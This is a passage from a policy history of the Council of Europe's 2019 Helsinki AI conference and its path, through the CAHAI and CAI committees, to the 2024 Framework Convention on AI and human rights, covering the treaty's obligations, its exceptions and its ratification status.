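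The preamble states the aim of developing AI "safely and for the benefit of all", but none of the twelve conclusions explains "safely". They deal with rights, discrimination, public debate and courts. They also make general demands for supervision and risk assessment, which a reader would have to stretch to cover a system that escapes human control. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had already raised human control of machines in 2017. Finland's closing report to the Ministers' Deputies, published by the Council of Europe, listed AI's "safe development" first among the points the conclusions had underlined, which makes safety sound more prominent than it is in the text.

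### Ethics and the case for a cautious text

On ethics, the drafters ended up between Häkkänen and Kaye. The minister had listed current law, self-regulation and ethical guidelines without ranking them. Point 11 puts the law first, as something everyone must comply with, and treats ethics and self-regulation as additions to it. That is close to Kaye's view, but the drafters kept only the part nobody disputed, that ethics codes complement the law, and left out his insistence that they were no substitute for it. A company that preferred voluntary principles could therefore quote point 11 with approval.

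There is a reasonable case for leaving out a call for a treaty. The participants disagreed about whether new law was necessary, and even critics of ethics codes, such as Kaye, had not asked for a new convention. Nobody had yet systematically examined where existing law fell short, so a call for a treaty would have assumed the result of the work that point 12 asks for. It might also have led reluctant governments to disown the text. Kleijssen wanted the conclusions to guide the foreign ministers' session in May, and a modest text that nobody openly opposed was more useful for that purpose than a bold but contested one.

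The drawback is that it would be very hard to show that anyone had ignored the conclusions. Mijatović's recommendation to national authorities that May, which did not need the agreement of 400 people at a conference, was more specific. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019) lists the recommendation's ten areas, which include human rights impact assessments, public consultation, and data protection and privacy.

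## From the conference to CAHAI and the treaty, 2019 to 2026

Kleijssen could have his staff study a legal instrument for AI, as he had promised at the close of the conference, but he needed the governments' agreement to do anything more. Their foreign ministers were due to meet in Helsinki in May for the organisation's 70th anniversary.

### The Secretary General's report and the ministers' decision

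Jagland (2019) put the idea to the governments in April in *Ready for future challenges*, his report for the May session. Its document number, SG(2019)1, appears in many later documents. By 10 April, about six weeks after the conference, Whitham (2019), an official in the Information Society Department, had emailed the report to the committee responsible for media and the information society. The email, *Report by the Secretary General for the Ministerial Session in Helsinki*, pointed out the pages on AI.

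Jagland named AI as one of three immediate challenges, along with forced labour and growing inequality. He gave it about three pages and wrote mostly about other things, such as political pressure on courts, Russia's unpaid dues and the organisation's budget. He described a market in which companies collect data on people's behaviour, use it to predict what they will do, and sell the predictions, often without those people's knowledge. He warned that opaque filters could restrict legitimate speech and that facial recognition could limit people's freedom of assembly and movement.

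He argued that the work already under way was important but not enough, because there were still no commonly agreed rules to protect rights. He wanted rules that were "clear, binding and enforceable", and wanted countries outside Europe to help shape them. But he asked the ministers only to explore whether a new legal instrument on AI was feasible.

The ministers responded on 17 May 2019, the last day of Finland's chairmanship. They instructed the Deputies to examine the "feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI, based on consultations that would include governments, companies and campaign groups. On forced labour, Jagland had suggested considering a protocol to the convention on human trafficking, but the ministers asked only for ways of "strengthening action".

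"Legal framework" was a less committal term than Jagland's "new legal instrument". It could mean a treaty, a set of recommendations or both, and the ministers did not repeat his call for binding rules. They had ordered a study, which was easy for 47 governments to agree on because a government that opposed a treaty could support the study and argue about the result later.

Kleijssen soon gave a bolder account of the decision. According to a summary of the EuroDIG session that June, he presented it as a mandate to establish a legal instrument. Others in the session were unconvinced that one was needed. Olivier Bringer of the European Commission saw no reason to start afresh when so much legislation already existed, and thought regulators needed more resources instead. Max Senges of Google wanted work on principles and ethics rather than regulation. The main dispute from the February conference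 was still unresolved a month after the ministers' decision.

### CAHAI's mandate and first meeting

The Deputies set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) on 11 September 2019. The Council of Europe's short notice *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 11 September 2019* (2019) describes this as follow-up to the May session. The Deputies approved the committee only until the end of the year, which gave it time for one meeting. The reason was probably budgeting, because the organisation plans its committees two years at a time and a new period began in January 2020. In November 2019 the Committee of Ministers approved the programme for 2020 and 2021, and CAHAI's mandate then ran to 31 December 2021.

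The Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), which sets out the extended mandate, repeats the ministers' instruction almost word for word. CAHAI had to complete the feasibility study and produce the potential elements of a legal framework, taking account of existing treaties and work in other international organisations. It also had to deliver a progress report by 31 May 2020.

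CAHAI's membership was a bigger change. The earlier expert committee on algorithms was small, and nearly half its members were independent experts. Every member state could send officials "of the highest possible rank" with expertise in digital governance and AI law to CAHAI, and each state had one vote. The European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See could take part without voting, as could internet companies and campaign groups. A treaty needs governments that will sign it, so it made sense to involve them from the start.

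CAHAI had few resources for its task. It could hold two three-day plenary meetings a year, with a yearly meeting budget of €113,600 and one and a half staff posts to support it. The meeting budget was still more than three times the earlier expert committee's.

CAHAI first met in Strasbourg from 18 to 20 November 2019. Kleijssen and a fellow director chaired the meeting until the members elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia as chair. According to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019), members wanted to map AI's risks and opportunities, as well as the soft law and treaties that already applied to it, before deciding whether to define AI at all. One agenda item was titled "From soft law and ethical principles to a binding legal framework?", but the members agreed only that they needed to reflect further on what kind of legal framework would be most suitable.

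### Did the conference build momentum for CAHAI?

The ministers ordered the study eleven weeks after the conference, which was fast for an organisation that had needed more than six years to revise its data protection convention. When the Parliamentary Assembly had asked for action on AI in 2017, the Deputies had offered no new instrument. Attitudes had clearly changed by 2019, but the conference is only one possible reason. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had become front-page news in March 2018, and the ministers had adopted their declaration on manipulation two weeks before the conference.

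The wording of the documents is better evidence. The ministers drew on two texts, as a comparison of short phrases shows:

| | Conclusions, point 12 (February) | Jagland's AI section (April) | Ministers' decision (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | "identify possible gaps" | No equivalent | "identifying gaps" |
| Soft law | "sector-specific recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct" | No equivalent | "sector specific recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct" |
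| Anything further | "further measures" | "binding and non-binding frameworks" | "if required, other instruments" |
| Feasibility | No equivalent | "explore the feasibility of a new legal instrument" | "examine the feasibility" of "a legal framework" |
| Stages of AI covered | "development, design and deployment" | "development, design and application" | "development, design and application" |

The match on soft law is too close to be a coincidence. The ministers put this sentence above their instructions on both AI and human trafficking, although its wording came from a text on AI. But the part on the feasibility study, which led to CAHAI, follows Jagland's report down to the word "application", and his report is the only reference document the ministers cited.

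This does not quite separate the conference from the report, since Kleijssen had made much the same proposal in his Helsinki speech. In the text published by the Council of Europe, he spoke of an instrument that "sets a general framework" for AI in line with the organisation's standards. Jagland's sentence six weeks later is nearly identical. One may have copied the other, or the same officials may have drafted both. The plan existed by the afternoon of 27 February, and probably earlier, because Jagland had raised a possible framework convention when he opened the conference. The idea therefore cannot have come from the panels.

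Several official accounts omit the conference. Jagland's report listed the organisation's existing work on AI, including the ethical charter for courts and the declaration on manipulation, but did not mention the conference he had opened. In an October information note on its AI work, the Council of Europe (2019) traced CAHAI to the May decision and also omitted the conference. The Council of Europe's *Committee of Ministers*, a chapter on the year's highlights, did the same. At the end of CAHAI's first meeting, Strojin thanked France, which had taken over the chairmanship in May, for supporting the committee's establishment, but the minutes contain no thanks to Finland.

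These omissions matter less than they might seem to. Officials normally trace a committee's mandate to the formal decision behind it, and a conference has no formal standing. Strojin had an obvious reason to thank France, which held the chairmanship when the Deputies created CAHAI and whose ambassador gave a reception for the participants. Jagland's omission is harder to explain, because he was arguing for action and could have cited 400 people who had just discussed it.

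Kleijssen gave a contrasting account at the Internet Governance Forum on 27 November 2019. According to Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019), he said that 47 governments had agreed in May, "following the Helsinki Conference", to start working on legal frameworks for AI. The other participants in the session agreed that the conference had been important. However, "following" may mean only "after". Kleijssen had also helped to run the conference, and at least three of the other participants had attended it.

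Most plausibly, the organisation's own officials already wanted a legal instrument, tried out the idea in Helsinki, and then took it to the ministers through the Secretary General's report. The conference would have helped by showing governments that the subject had political support and that a proposal for new law drew no strong public opposition. Finland, which hosted the conference and chaired the May session, could also have argued for an instrument in private. But this is an inference from the sequence of events and the shared wording. A record of the Deputies' discussions between March and May would be better evidence, especially if it included a government explaining that the conference had changed its mind.

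### From feasibility study to treaty

The Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on algorithms in April 2020, but the Helsinki conference had little influence on it, since the first draft predated the conference. CAHAI finished its feasibility study in December 2020. In December 2021, it adopted a document on the possible elements of a legal framework, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

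The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 with a mandate to set up an international negotiation. The governments now stated that the framework could include a binding instrument with common principles, alongside binding or non-binding texts for particular sectors. This was close to the mixture Jagland had asked for in 2019.

CAI held its first meeting in April 2022, a few weeks after the Council of Europe expelled Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. The 46 remaining member states negotiated with the European Union, the United States and ten other non-member states, among them Japan, Australia and Peru. Companies, academics and campaign groups also took part. Access Now, which had wanted some uses of AI ruled out in advance, was an observer.

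The negotiators published drafts during 2023 and finished the text at their tenth meeting, in March 2024. The ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, five years to the day after they ordered the study in Helsinki. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, and the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union were among the first ten signatories, according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention*.

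### What the treaty requires, and of whom

States that join the Framework Convention must keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. The Council of Europe lists seven principles, including human dignity, equality, transparency and reliability. It also lists privacy, which the Helsinki conclusions did not. States must also assess the risks repeatedly and act to reduce them. The treaty does not prohibit any particular use of AI, but it provides for national authorities to introduce bans or moratoria.

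The treaty also partly meets Kaye's precondition for any remedy, which the Helsinki drafters had left out. States must ensure that relevant information about AI systems is documented and available to the people affected, and that it is enough for them to challenge both a decision and the use of the system itself. People must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human.

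This is still less than a clear duty to tell every welfare claimant that an algorithm has ranked their claim. In its April 2024 opinion on the draft, the Parliamentary Assembly argued that the text could have been clearer on this point. It wanted each government to be required to tell citizens when it uses AI in administrative processes that lead to legally binding decisions.

The treaty has large exceptions. It does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A conference of the parties, made up of the governments' own representatives, reviews how well the parties carry out the treaty and can make recommendations.

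The treaty differs most from the Helsinki conclusions in its treatment of private companies. Point 9 of the conclusions called for remedies "within public and private remits" and did not distinguish between the two. Article 3 of the treaty fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks, as long as these measures fit the treaty's object and purpose.

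Norway, Ukraine and the European Union have each declared how they will do this, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an official register, contains all three declarations:

- Norway will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors. Those chapters include the one on remedies, so this is the closest match to what the conference asked for.
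- Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, without specifying them.
- The European Union will apply the same chapters as Norway, but through its own AI Act, to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. It added that other EU laws may contribute.

Suppose a private employer uses software to reject job applicants, and a rejected applicant suspects discrimination. Once Norway had ratified the treaty, it would have to give her the treaty's remedies against the employer. In the EU, her rights would depend on the AI Act and other EU laws. In Ukraine, the treaty would require the government to address the risk in some way, but its provisions on remedies might not apply to the employer.

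The conclusions were therefore broader than the treaty, but the treaty is stronger, at least on paper. A government could ignore point 9 without breaking any law, whereas even the weaker option under Article 3 legally binds a state that ratifies. The Parliamentary Assembly was not satisfied with this compromise, noting that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. It urged member states to accept the full obligations for private actors when they ratified.

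### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch register listed 21 signatories: the European Union, fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at the ministers' session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Finland and France, which chaired the Committee of Ministers in 2019 while CAHAI was being set up, have not signed in their own names, but the EU has declared that the treaty applies throughout EU territory as far as its powers extend.

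Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. The European Union is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are needed, three of them from member states. The Swiss government is preparing a bill to implement the treaty, with provisions on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision.

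Some websites wrongly state that the treaty is already in force. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) reported that the treaty had enough ratifications to enter into force on 1 November 2025, and named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. The register lists no ratification by any of the three.
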